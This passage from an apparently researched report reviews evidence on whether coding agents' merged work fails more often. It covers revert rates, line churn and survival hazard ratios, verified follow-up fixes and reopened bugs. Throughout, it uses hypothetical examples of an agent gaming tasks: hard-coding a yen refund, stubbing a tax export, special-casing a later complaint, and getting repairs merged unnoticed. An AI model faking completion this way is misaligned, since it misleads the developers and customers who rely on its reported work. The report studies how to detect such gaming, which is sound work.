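Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits from agent PRs and sorted the reasons into eight categories. The largest was unintended side effects and overengineering, at 22.33%, followed by functional incorrectness at 22.13%, code quality problems at 17.71% and dependency management at 12.47%. They conclude that agents have more trouble with scope and context than with purely functional defects.

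Gamed work would probably fall under functional incorrectness if it appeared in these categories at all. A hard-coded refund does too little to count as overengineering, though a stub might count as a dependency problem. The categories cover what was wrong with the code but not how the agent came to write it, so they cannot separate a faked solution from an honest mistake. If many of these commits were made before the merge, they may also reflect the problems reviewers notice more than the ones they miss.

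Revert messages often don't give a usable reason for the revert. *ReDef* used an AI model to examine each revert's message together with the original change, and kept only the reverts that clearly removed a defect. This reduced 6,257 candidates to 3,164, mostly because the messages did not explain the revert well enough. Some reverts have nothing to do with defects, such as those that follow a policy change or undo a formatting change. A team that wants to learn from its reverts would benefit from requiring a sentence of explanation, since the default message only identifies the reverted commit.

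The best figures on timing come from the 2018 Linux study, which predates coding agents. Among reverted patches that fixed warnings from code-checking tools, the median delay before the revert was 250 days. For patches that a tool had generated from known fix patterns, it was 20 days. A 90-day window like Kraishan's would miss more than half of the reverts in the first group but catch more than half of those in the second, and Gupta's window is shorter still. Gamed work could resemble either group, depending on how it fails. If a stub that breaks the first deployment is reverted at all, it would be reverted quickly. Yen refund code that fails only for rare orders might take as long to be reverted as patches in the first group.

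### What a low revert rate means for gaming

A revert rate depends on how many changes are faulty, how many of the faults people notice, and how often they respond by reverting the change. Suppose that 10% of merged PRs are faulty, people notice half of the faults in time, and the team reverts one in twenty of the PRs that caused them. Leaving aside reverts for other reasons, the rate is 2.5 per 1,000 merged PRs. Halving any one of the three numbers gives 1.25 per 1,000, and these two rates are close to Gupta's figures for humans and Codex. Of the three possible changes, only a smaller share of faulty PRs would suggest that the agent had done better work, and easier tasks could also explain that.

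Differences in revert rates may well reflect task choice. Microsoft's .NET team, reviewing ten months of Copilot PRs, cautions that people keep complex work that needs judgment and give the agent more bounded tasks. The effect could be large. In the Linux study, developers reverted 2.81% of the patches that people had written without tool support, but about 0.3% of each of the two tool-supported kinds. The tool-supported patches dealt with narrow, well-understood problems, so the ninefold gap does not necessarily reflect greater skill.

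Gupta tried to test this by comparing PRs from the same developers. Their median AI PR changed 171 lines and their median non-AI PR changed 143, so they were apparently not reserving small jobs for agents. Among PRs that changed one file, the revert rate was 3.36 per 1,000 with AI and 2.99 without. Among PRs that changed more than ten files, it was 2.57 with AI and 3.57 without.

This evidence is useful, but size is a weak stand-in for difficulty. Renaming a function in 40 files is a large but fairly safe change, while changing one line in the refund code can be risky. Gupta also concedes that a developer's decision to write a change by hand may be related to its risk. The same-developer comparison narrows the gap too. In the main table, the four agents together had about 1.9 reverts per 1,000 merges, but the AI rates for the developers in this comparison range from 2.38 to 3.36. Part of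 the agents' overall advantage may therefore come from who uses them and in which projects.

Teams may also respond differently to faults in agent code. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix wording in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. As in the yen example, reverting a failed bug fix only brings the old bug back, so an agent that mostly fixes bugs might have a low revert rate even when its fixes fail. This cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenHands had both more bug-fix commits and a higher revert rate than people did. But there is other evidence that teams can repair agent code instead of removing it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a study in which agent code disappeared about as fast as human code but received more corrective maintenance.

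The revert record can't rule out undetected faults, the possibility that matters most for gaming. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The revert rate may have stayed flat because the lost reviews had been catching few faults, or because fewer people now know the code well enough to notice when something is wrong.

A high revert rate is also hard to interpret. In Gupta's data, Devin had the highest revert rate but the fewest critical issues in review, at 0.038 per 10,000 merged lines compared with 0.099 for humans. It was at or below the human level in every type of fault that Gupta searched for except configuration errors. Gupta tentatively suggests that Devin sometimes completed the wrong task, which would lead to a revert without leaving a recognisable bug for a reviewer to flag. Gamed work could produce the same pattern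 if the code was tidy but did not do what the ticket specified. So could an honest misunderstanding or chance, since there were only about 39 reverts. Comparing those PRs with their tickets would probably show which explanation is right, but the rate alone cannot.

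## Is agent-written code rewritten sooner?

Researchers measure churn and survival by tracking the lines themselves instead of the labels on later changes. Both measures therefore include unlabeled rewrites that revert counts miss, but they also include reformatting, renaming and any new feature that changes a line.

### Churn, survival and the hazard ratio

Two-week churn follows a simple formula:

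churn = 100% × (lines changed or deleted within 14 days) ÷ (lines added)

Suppose an agent's PR adds 200 lines to the shop's refund code. Over the next two weeks, developers change 12 of them and delete 6, so the two-week churn is 18 ÷ 200 = 9%. If they rewrite another 30 lines on day 20, the two-week churn is still 9%.

Survival measures how long each merged line stays unmodified, with no fixed cut-off. Researchers report it as S(t), the share of lines still unmodified t days after the merge. In the example, S(14) is 91% and S(20) is 76%. A line usually stops counting as surviving at its first edit, even if that edit changes only one character.

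Lines that merged shortly before a study ended are a complication, because nobody knows how long they will last. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the shares of lines that got through each day:

S(t) = product over all days i up to t of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of lines that changed on day i, and nᵢ is the number of unmodified lines that the researchers were still following. Suppose 10 of 100 lines change on day 10, which leaves 90%. Another 30 lines merged too late for the researchers to follow them to day 40. If 6 of the remaining 60 change that day, the estimated share of lines still unmodified is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

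Researchers can compare agent and human lines using a hazard ratio (HR), which is the hazard for agent lines divided by the hazard for human lines. The hazard is the chance that a line nobody has changed yet will change on a given day. If it is 1.6 in 1,000 for agent lines and 2 in 1,000 for human lines, the HR is 0.8. An HR below 1 means that agent lines last longer, and an HR above 1 means that they change sooner. If the ratio stays constant over time, the agent survival curve equals the human curve raised to the power of the HR. For example, if 70% of human lines survive six months, an HR of 0.8 implies that about 75% of agent lines do (0.7^0.8), and an HR of 1.25 implies about 64%.

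### GitClear and the fear of disposable code

Concern about the durability of AI-written code began largely with reports by GitClear, a code-analytics company. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), GitClear analysed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that two-week churn was rising as AI coding assistants spread.

This was a reasonable cause for concern but weak evidence about agents. GitClear measured churn across all code together, so other changes in how teams worked could have caused the rise. The data also end in 2023, when AI tools mostly completed code as a developer typed and did not yet open PRs. Rahman and colleagues turned the concern into a testable claim that teams merge agent code quickly but modify or delete it soon afterwards. They call this the disposable code hypothesis.

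### What the studies found

One study followed 648,959 lines added by 2,794 merged PRs in 215 repositories from the AIDev dataset. It tracked each line from the merge until the end of 2025, a period of at least five months. It compared agent lines only with human lines in the same repository and weighted every PR equally, however many lines it added. The hazard ratio for a line being changed, agent versus human, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agent lines lasted somewhat longer. By the end of the period, later commits had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. When every line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference.

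The advantage came from Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor, which the study groups together as supervised agents because a developer sets them to work and checks the result. The group's HR was 0.76. Devin, to which teams hand over whole tasks, had an HR of 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11).

Agents as a whole barely differed from people in GitClear's two-week window (HR 1.01). Later commits changed 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines in that time, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. The overall difference appeared later, with an HR of 0.85 between day 14 and day 90 and 0.65 after that.

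Timing may explain part of this late gap. The supervised agents' PRs had a median merge date of 18 June 2025, compared with 9 April for human PRs, so their later months fell in a different part of the year. Among PRs merged from mid-May onwards, Devin's lines also outlasted human ones (HR 0.61). But when Rahman and colleagues compared only PRs from the same repository and month, the HR for supervised agents was 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24), which is too imprecise to show whether the advantage is real.

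A second large study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), followed lines in 182 repositories with sustained agent activity from May 2025 to May 2026. The HR was 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45), again compatible with no difference. In the raw counts, 75.8% of agent lines survived to the end, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. The HR allows for this difference in age, compares code within the same repository, and adjusts for the kind of file.

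The HR varies widely between projects. Xia and Miller estimated it separately for each of 177 projects and tested whether six project characteristics explained the differences. Only the share of PRs merged without review had a statistically clear association with the HR, which was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points. This is the direction one would expect if review removes bad work before the merge. However, the result only just reached significance, and the six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation.

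Popescu and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about agents in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They took the first commit of each PR and checked whether its added lines were still unchanged up to three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits by any of the five agents, though the differences were small. A commit fails this test if even one of those lines changes, so long commits fail more easily than short ones. Three weeks is also close to the early period in which Rahman and colleagues saw no advantage for agents.

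### Two measures based on files

The remaining figures count later activity in whole files, which is cheaper than following lines. Kraishan counted the commits that touched a PR's most-changed file in the 90 days after the merge, and divided by the number of lines the PR had changed:

churn = 100 × (follow-up commits to the file) ÷ (lines the PR changed)

The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human median, while Codex and Devin were about equal to it.

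Claude Code's tenfold advantage probably comes from the formula, which divides follow-up commits by PR size. Its median PR changed 495 lines, and the median human PR changed 52. If each file receives three follow-up commits, the Claude Code PR scores 0.6 and the human one scores 5.8. Without the division by size, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible. Copilot's result is more robust, since its files also received fewer follow-up commits in the raw count.

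Gupta used Greptile's customer data from April 2026 to measure how often a different author edited one of a PR's files within seven days. This happened to 5.7% of Codex PRs, 8.1% of Claude PRs, 8.8% of Cursor PRs, 10.0% of human PRs and 13.5% of Devin PRs. Gupta excluded edits by the same author because these are usually planned continuations. The figures cover the approximately 40% of merged PRs for which Greptile had a record of files its reviewer had commented on.

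The exclusion may put Devin at a disadvantage. Devin normally opens PRs from its own account, so a developer's corrections count as edits by a different author. Most PRs by the other agents appear under the developer's name, so that developer's corrections don't count. The figures also pool all of Greptile's customers, and teams that use Devin may simply edit their files more often. Gupta thinks the share of merged lines still in place after three months is the better measure, but Greptile does not store the changes needed to calculate it.

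### Why the results disagree

These studies examined different code and measured it differently. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by the same team as *Will It Survive?*, separates the two causes by reusing the earlier paper's 215 repositories and varying only the method. It runs 88 specifications, each a different combination of defensible choices about how to track lines, which files to include, how to weight the units, what to count as a change, and whether to compare code across repositories or within them. Half of the specifications compare the supervised agents with people, and the other half compare Devin with people.

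The choice of tracking method has a large effect. The simplest method follows a line by its number. If a colleague inserts three lines above the hard-coded yen line at line 40, this method records a change, although the yen line has only moved to line 43. Identity tracking follows the line itself through moves and renamed files.

On the same sample of lines, line-number tracking recorded changes to 64.5% of human lines, and identity tracking recorded changes to 29.0%. In a manual check of 299 lines, weighted to represent the sample, 35.9% of the changes recorded by line-number tracking were real, compared with 98.7% for identity tracking. The false changes affected human code more than Devin's, so Devin's hazard ratio was 0.99 with line-number tracking and 1.29 with identity tracking.

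Third-party code and build output cause a similar distortion. When a project regenerates such a file, every line can change at once. In this dataset, 96% of the lines in these files came from human PRs, most of them from a single file. Including these lines made human code look so short-lived that the hazard ratio for both agent groups was below 0.4, compared with about 0.9 without them.

When a few PRs are very large, the share of code rewritten can depend heavily on whether each line or each PR gets equal weight. Suppose an agent merges 100 PRs of 10 lines each, and developers soon rewrite half the lines in every one. It also merges one PR of 9,000 lines that nobody touches. If every line has the same weight, the share rewritten is 500 of 10,000 lines, or 5%. If every PR has the same weight, it is almost 50%. Both figures are correct, but the first reflects how long a typical line lasts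 and the second how long the code in a typical PR lasts.

Devin's data are similar to this example. One PR added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the dataset, and later commits changed only 4.8% of that PR's lines. Across all repositories, Devin's HR was 0.90 with equal weight for each line, 1.19 with equal weight for each PR, and 1.56 with equal weight for each block of adjacent lines. Removing that PR raised the line-weighted HR from 0.90 to 1.42.

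Comparing code across repositories mixes the effect of the author with the effect of the project. Devin appeared in only 31 of the 215 repositories, and these had a median of 9 contributors, compared with 4 in the others. A larger team may edit code sooner, whoever wrote it. Whether agent or human code is changed more also varies by project. In one repository, later commits changed 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of the human lines, while in another they changed 73.3% of the supervised agents' lines and 1.3% of the human lines.

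When the researchers compared Devin with people only within the same repositories, none of the 22 specifications showed a clear difference. This is weak reassurance, because the comparison covered only 31 repositories and could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. Developers might be rewriting Devin's code at twice the rate of human code, and a study this small could easily fail to detect it.

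The last choice is whether to cluster errors by repository, which affects how certain an estimate is. A developer who reformats a file and changes 5,000 lines has made one decision, but a model that treats lines as independent counts it as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence. Clustering accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. For Devin's line-based HR of 0.90, clustering widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

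When lines were treated as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications that compared code across repositories gave evidence that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. Clustering errors by repository was enough to reduce that number to 3. When the researchers shuffled the author labels at random, they got similar results often enough that chance could explain the remaining 3.

The table shows how much the hazard ratio (HR) for the same merged PRs can vary. An asterisk marks estimates whose interval excludes 1 after clustering by repository. The capped sample includes at most 20 files per PR and 100 lines per file.

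| Comparison with human code | Devin | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| All repositories, every line counts once | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| All repositories, every PR counts once | 1.19 | 0.72* |
| All repositories, every block of adjacent lines counts once | 1.56* | 0.83 |
| All repositories, third-party and generated files included | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Capped sample, identity tracking | 1.29 | 0.67* |
| Capped sample, line-number tracking | 0.99 | 0.77* |
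| Same repository only, every line counts once | 1.06 | 0.81 |

For the supervised agents, the direction of the result hardly depends on the method. Of their 44 hazard ratios, 42 are below 1. With errors clustered by repository, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 specifications, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one, which tracked code by line number, the least accurate method. Random shuffling rarely produced so many results in the agents' favour. But the finding applies mostly to Copilot, whose hazard ratio within repositories was 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95). No other agent's interval excluded 1.

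The researchers also approximated the published designs on their own data. With Xia and Miller's approach, they again found no clear difference (HR 0.92). With an approach like that of Popescu and colleagues, 91.7% of human lines were unmodified after three weeks, which was more than for Cursor (77.2%), Claude Code (81.8%) and Devin (88.6%) but less than for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). Within repositories, only Copilot clearly differed from people. With Kraishan's measure, Copilot again had lower churn than people, but Claude Code did not. No agent differed from people on this measure once the model allowed for differences between repositories.

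This evidence does not clearly show that agent code as a whole is rewritten sooner than human code, and Copilot's code may last longer. The data for Devin are inconclusive. The re-analysis uses the same PRs as *Will It Survive?*, so it is not an independent confirmation. Those PRs were all merged before August 2025, and later agents may differ. Xia and Miller provide the main independent support, with data up to May 2026. In all these studies, some code counted as human may contain undisclosed AI work.

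### Churn as a signal of gaming

None of these researchers looked for gamed completions, and a small number of them would barely change an average rewrite rate. Suppose 5% of an agent's merged lines come from gamed work, and developers rewrite 20% of those lines within two weeks, compared with 10% of the rest. The agent's churn is then 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10% = 10.5%, compared with 10% if it had gamed nothing. That difference of half a percentage point is much smaller than the ordinary differences between agents. Inspecting the rewritten lines would also be an inefficient way to find the gaming, since fewer than one in ten of them would come from gamed work.

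The example favors churn as a signal, because it assumes that developers rewrite gamed code twice as often. Some gaming hardly affects churn. If the yen PR adds 40 lines and only one is hard-coded, replacing that line gives a churn of 2.5%, which looks healthy. The developer could also add a correct conversion that runs before the hard-coded line and leave the old line in place, in which case churn would be zero despite the repair.

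Most edits also don't fix defects. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, only about a quarter of the commits that modified agent or human lines did so. Among edits that changed a line's content, 18.8% changed only whitespace. To satisfy a project's style rules, one commit modified 128 lines that Devin had written, and only 17 of those edits changed the structure of the code. A churn count would include all 128 lines, just as it would if the team had discarded a useless solution.

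How soon code changes depends heavily on which file it is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files touched by agent PRs would change again. A model that used the words in the code scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simpler model that used only the file's size and its number of recent changes scored 0.78. A hard-coded line may therefore disappear from a busy file within days as part of unrelated work, but stay in a quiet one for years. Lines in test files also tended to last longer (hazard ratio 0.73), so people are less likely to edit a weakened test than code elsewhere.

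Rahman and colleagues also recorded when later commits had changed at least a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the added lines in a block or file. This stricter measure comes closer to capturing gaming that forces a team to start again, such as a stub in place of a real library. Agent code as a whole reached each threshold later than human code, and Devin's did not clearly differ. This is evidence against teams discarding agent work wholesale. It doesn't rule out occasional stubs, for the same reason that average churn doesn't, and fixing a single hard-coded line in an otherwise sound block would not reach any of the thresholds.

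Long survival is even harder to interpret than early churn. Suppose the shop's function for exporting refund records for tax inspections is a stub that produces an empty file. Nobody has a reason to edit it until an inspector asks for the records, so after a year all its lines are intact and it ranks among the shop's most durable code. The payment code works, but its lines are replaced much sooner because the team extends it every month.

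Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that code that survives is not necessarily good, since it may be in a rarely changed part of a system. They saw no sign that defects surfaced later in agent code than in human code. However, they inferred the reasons for edits from keywords in commit messages, did not check those labels against human judgement, and could follow even the oldest lines for only about a year.

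A team would also need to know how often the code had run and whether anyone had checked the results before treating survival as evidence of sound work. If customers have received hundreds of correct refunds in yen and nobody has edited the code, it probably works, but the code's age is no evidence of that if no customer has asked for a refund in yen.

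## How often does merged agent work need a later fix?

Both churn and Kraishan's tally of follow-up commits include edits to code that had nothing wrong with it. A repair is much stronger evidence of failure, because somebody must have found a fault before fixing it. It is also the most likely response to a gamed bug fix.

Repairs are hard to recognise. A commit message may begin with "fix" when the commit only tidies formatting, and developers sometimes describe a real repair as a new feature. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they handle such cases.

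### From candidate fixes to verified ones

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a PR as a candidate fix if it had a fix label and shared a file with a PR merged in the previous 30 days. In a busy file, many such PRs have nothing to do with the earlier change. Two of the researchers therefore compared the titles, descriptions, commit messages and edits to shared files in 50 pairs of PRs. They agreed on whether the later PR was a direct fix for the earlier one in 45 pairs.

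The researchers used those 45 pairs to develop an AI judge, running on Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled the remaining 4,716 pairs. One researcher then checked 100 of the judge's labels and agreed with 54 of the 60 that marked a direct fix. The judge was equally precise for repairs of agent PRs and of human PRs, so its errors should not bias the comparison much.

Verification removed most of the candidate fixes, reducing the share of agent PRs with a fix from 22.9% to 4.5%, or about 4.1% after correcting for the judge's mistakes. A team that only counted later "fix" PRs in the same files would find about five times as many failures as this stricter method does. The true rate is probably above 4.1% because the rules for selecting candidates miss some repairs.

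To compare agents with people, the researchers used only PRs that they could follow for 30 days before 28 June 2025, when their human data end. In that period, 74 of 2,012 agent PRs (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human PRs (2.34%) had a verified fix. Some repositories fix things more often than others, whoever wrote the code, so they also calculated a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which compares PRs only within the same repository:

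OR = Σ (aᵢ × dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) ÷ Σ (bᵢ × cᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

For repository i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of agent PRs with and without a verified fix, cᵢ and dᵢ are the same numbers for human PRs, and nᵢ is the total number of PRs. Suppose a repository has 10 agent PRs, 2 of which needed a fix, and 20 human PRs, 2 of which needed a fix. It adds 2 × 18 ÷ 30 = 1.2 to the upper sum and 8 × 2 ÷ 30 = 0.53 to the lower one. Its own odds ratio is 2.25. A repository with only one kind of PR adds nothing to either sum.

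Across 218 repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). For candidate fixes, the ratio was 1.41 (1.19 to 1.68). The absolute difference is small. By these figures, about 14 more agent merges per 1,000 had a verified fix than the human rate would predict. Honest mistakes could account for all 14, and the count leaves out any gamed change that nobody noticed.

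The ratio may also be too high. The researchers looked for later fixes among the same two sets of PRs, and the human set is a curated table of 5,044 merged PRs. If that table omits many human PRs in these repositories, the method misses fixes that people made. This would mostly lower the measured fix rate of human PRs, because people made 89% of the verified fixes to them.

For both agents and people, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, and the gap between the two groups appeared on the first day. These early fixes are presumably for faults that show up as soon as someone uses the code.

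Verified later fixes followed 5.5% of Codex's PRs, 3.7% of Devin's and 3.5% of Copilot's. Yet Codex also had the lowest revert rate of the agents in both Kraishan's and Gupta's data. The PRs come from different periods and projects, so the comparison is rough. Still, it supports the suspicion that an agent can have a low revert rate because teams repair its faults with new changes, rather than because it makes fewer of them.

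A high number of commits before the merge was one warning sign of a later fix. Within a repository, an agent PR with ten times as many commits as another of similar size had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. Commit count is useful for finding difficult tasks, but it may be little help in detecting gaming, because a hard-coded line can pass the test on the first attempt and merge as a single commit.

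### Corrective edits and their labels

For each line that a later commit changed or removed, Xia and Miller classified the purpose of that commit. They called a commit corrective if it mainly fixed a bug or security flaw, or undid an earlier change. They used a program to score each commit by its message and the kinds of file it touched, and used a language model to classify the unclear cases.

Agent lines underwent corrective changes sooner than human lines in the same repository, with a hazard ratio of 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Bug fixes account for most of this difference. By 180 days after the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Overall survival did not clearly differ, partly because changes to formatting, releases and build settings affected agent lines less often. A team that looked only at churn would have missed the difference in corrective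 changes.

This is weaker evidence of failure than a verified fix, because the label describes the later commit, not the agent's line. If a developer fixes a rounding error in the shop's tax code and renames a variable in the same commit, the rename may also change a correct line in the refund code. Xia and Miller would count that line as corrected.

The result also depends on the labeling method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied a similar design to its own set of PRs, all merged before August 2025. With keyword labels, the corrective hazard ratio was 0.68, which would mean that agent code needed fewer repairs than human code. With labels from language models, it was 1.37. Neither estimate was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and 0.14).

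The keyword labels are less reliable. On 618 commits that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the keyword rules reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The language models reached about 0.7, roughly the level at which two people agreed with each other. Keyword rules mostly err by labelling too many commits as corrective. For example, they counted the commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines as a bug fix because its message starts with "fix:". Two of the three language models correctly labelled it as tidying.

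This does not refute Xia and Miller. Their classifier, which uses rules only as a first step, reached a kappa of 0.94 on 100 hand-labelled commits, and 1.37 lies well inside their confidence interval. But the re-analysis also found that, after correction for the language models' errors, about 24% of the commits that modified code were corrective, whether the code came from supervised agents, Devin or people. That is harder to reconcile with Xia and Miller's result. One possible explanation is that their hazard ratio counts lines, so a few large bug fixes can raise it without changing the share of corrective commits.

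*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that files created by agents received fewer bug fixes than files created by people. The study sampled 508 files of each kind from the same 100 repositories and classified 3,238 later commits to them. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the commits to agent files and 16.8% of those to human files. That is about 36 bug-fix commits per 100 agent files and 56 per 100 human files.

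The study covers only new files, not agents' edits to existing code, and it leaves out Codex, whose commits carry no agent's name. The authors also warn that developers may avoid agent code they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may be unused. A stub for the tax export would have no bug fixes because nobody was using it.

New features were the most common type of commit to agent files, at 21.8%, compared with 15.1% for human files. Sawada and colleagues suggest that agent code often doesn't cover all the requirements, so people have to add the rest. If they are right, some repairs of gamed work may be labeled as features. A developer who replaces the stub might title the change "Add export of refund records", and a search for fixes would miss it.

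Agent code from 2025 and early 2026 probably needed somewhat more repair than human code in the same projects. Two studies with different methods found this difference, but both lower confidence limits are close to 1, and labelling errors or missing PRs could explain part of the gap. None of the studies separates gamed work from honest mistakes.

### Who repairs agent work?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the original PR also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. People opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. Other studies report a much larger role for people, but they count different things.

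| Study | What it counts | Time after the merge | Share made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes to agent PRs | 30 days | 27.4% |
| Xia and Miller | Agent lines changed by bug fixes | Up to 13 months | More than half |
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to files that agents created | At least 6 months | 83.2% |
| *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | PRs that modify Devin's lines | 30 days | 74.5% |
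| *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | PRs that modify supervised agents' lines | 30 days | 86.7% |
| *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | Commits that modify any agent lines | At least 5 months | 87.7% |

These figures could, in principle, all be right. Suppose a file that an agent created receives 20 later commits. People make 17 of them, mostly to extend the feature, and the agent makes 3. If 2 of the agent's commits and 1 of the human commits are repairs, people made 85% of the commits but only a third of the repairs.

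*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* suggests an explanation along these lines, but its figures for Devin don't support it. Of the 617 commits that modified Devin's code, agents made 88 and people made 529. Language models labelled roughly 15% of the agents' commits and about 25% of the people's as corrective. That is about 13 repairs by agents and 132 by people, so people made about nine-tenths of the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, by contrast, credit Devin with 72.7% of the verified fixes to its own PRs.

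The curated human table may explain more of the disagreement. It ends on 28 June 2025, while the agent PRs continue until 30 July. If the search for fixes covered only these PRs, it could find a repair that an agent merged in July but not one that a person merged. This would affect Copilot most, because none of its PRs with a verified fix is from the earlier period used for the human comparison. Copilot also has the highest rate of self-repair, at 95%. The 69.6% is therefore probably too high, and people probably made most of the repairs to agent code in 2025.

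The agents' share may have grown since then. In Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines. But people still had bugs to fix, and when a repository's share of agent-written code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was corrective were about 9% higher.

"The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, not the same session or developer. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which individual developers fixed about half of their own defects. That figure is not comparable with the 69.6%, because any of Copilot's thousands of users may have asked it for the repair.

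### What quiet self-repair hides

When an agent repairs its own work, the team may never notice that anything failed. Among the verified fixes opened by agents other than Codex, 76.4% contained only commits by agents. Someone presumably asked for the repair and merged it, but nobody had to work through the faulty code. A developer who finds the hard-coded yen line while fixing the refund by hand will probably recognise what happened, but one who pastes the customer's second complaint into a new ticket for the agent may not see the line.

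Telemetry can make gamed work look like higher output. Suppose an agent completes 100 tickets and games 10 of them. Customers complain about 6 of the 10, and the agent repairs those under new tickets. The records now show 106 merged PRs and 106 closed tickets, whereas an agent that did everything properly the first time would have 100 of each. A team that tracked only the hours its developers spent correcting agent code would miss almost all of this rework. Counting follow-up fixes would capture the 6 repairs, as long as the team includes fixes made by agents.

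An agent may change its own merged code soon after the merge to continue unfinished work rather than to repair it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge. When the researchers compared 20 of these changes with the original PRs, 14 continued the same feature or did the next item in a series. Copilot's changes to its own code came after a median of 42 days, and 14 of 20 sampled changes were later maintenance. A measure based only on how soon an agent changes its own code would therefore mostly pick up unfinished work by Devin.

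An agent can game the repair too. If the second complaint concerns an order of 8,000 yen, the agent might add another line that returns 8,000 for that order. The researchers suspect that reviewers read a follow-up from the same agent less carefully than a new contribution, although they did not test this. A third fix to the same function would be a stronger warning than the second, since it shows that the earlier repairs didn't fix the problem.

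### Reopened bugs

Bug trackers record failed fixes more directly. According to *Studying Re-opened Bugs in Open Source Software*, by Shihab, Ihara and colleagues, a bug is normally reported, fixed, verified and closed. If the bug turns out to persist, someone can change its status back to open. *Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017) reports that a reopened bug keeps its original number in the tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

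Reopened tickets are a good way to catch a bug fix that only appeared to work. If a yen refund fails again and the shop's support staff reopen the ticket, they link the failure to the task that the agent reported as done. Nobody has to guess from shared files whether the two problems are related, and the link holds even if the next repair is in a different file or comes more than 30 days later.

In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (2012), Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues treated bug reopening as a sign of how effective fixes are. They surveyed 358 Microsoft employees about why bugs are reopened and analysed Windows bug reports. Their statistical models included how the bug was found and the reputation of the person who reported it, so reopening may depend on more than the quality of the fix.

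Bugs were often reopened long before coding agents existed. *Developer Prioritization in Bug Repositories* (2017) used a dataset of 1,530 bugs from Eclipse, a programming tool, of which 246 (16%) had been reopened. That dataset was used to train prediction models, so it may not represent the whole project, and other counts for Eclipse projects are lower, at about 6 to 10%. *Software issues report for bug fixing process* (2023) cites research from 2010 in which bad fixes accounted for up to 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. If 8% of the bugs an agent fixes are reopened, it might be doing no worse than the people it works with.

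Many bugs are also reopened for reasons other than a false repair. Besides poor fixes, *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) lists ambiguous bug descriptions, changes in scope and inadequate testing as causes. A developer may also have closed the report without changing any code because they could not reproduce the fault. To use reopening as a check on agents, a team would have to count only bugs closed because a PR had merged. It would also need each ticket's history, since some projects give reopened bugs their own status and others set them back to open.

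The larger problem is that people often report a recurring fault in a new ticket. The next customer with a wrong yen refund is probably someone else who hasn't seen the first ticket and may not be allowed to reopen it. The symptom can also differ. If an accountant notices that the refund totals don't match the bank statement, the new ticket will be about accounting, and the original will stay closed. Support staff may also prefer a new ticket to one with a long history. If the agent faked a new feature instead of a bug fix, there is no original bug report to reopen.

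No one appears to have published reopening rates for bugs that coding agents closed, as of October 2026. The nearest evidence is the verified-fix rate, which includes a second repair whether or not anyone reopened the ticket. A team could measure both rates from its own tracker. Suppose agent PRs closed 200 bugs last quarter and people have since reopened 8 of them, or 4%. If a search of newer tickets shows that another 12 of those bugs were reported again, then 10% of the fixes failed, and the reopening rate alone would have missed more than half of those failures.

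## What do change failure rate, rework rate and incident counts register?

Change failure rate and rework rate are harder to tie to a particular piece of work than a follow-up fix or a reopened ticket, because they identify only a deployment, which may contain dozens of PRs. An incident may have nothing to do with a code change. But these measures reflect harm to the running service more directly than a count of edits does.

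### The two formulas

Both rates come from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines them as shares of deployments:

change failure rate = 100% × (deployments that need immediate intervention) ÷ (all deployments)

rework rate = 100% × (unplanned deployments made because of an incident in production) ÷ (all deployments)

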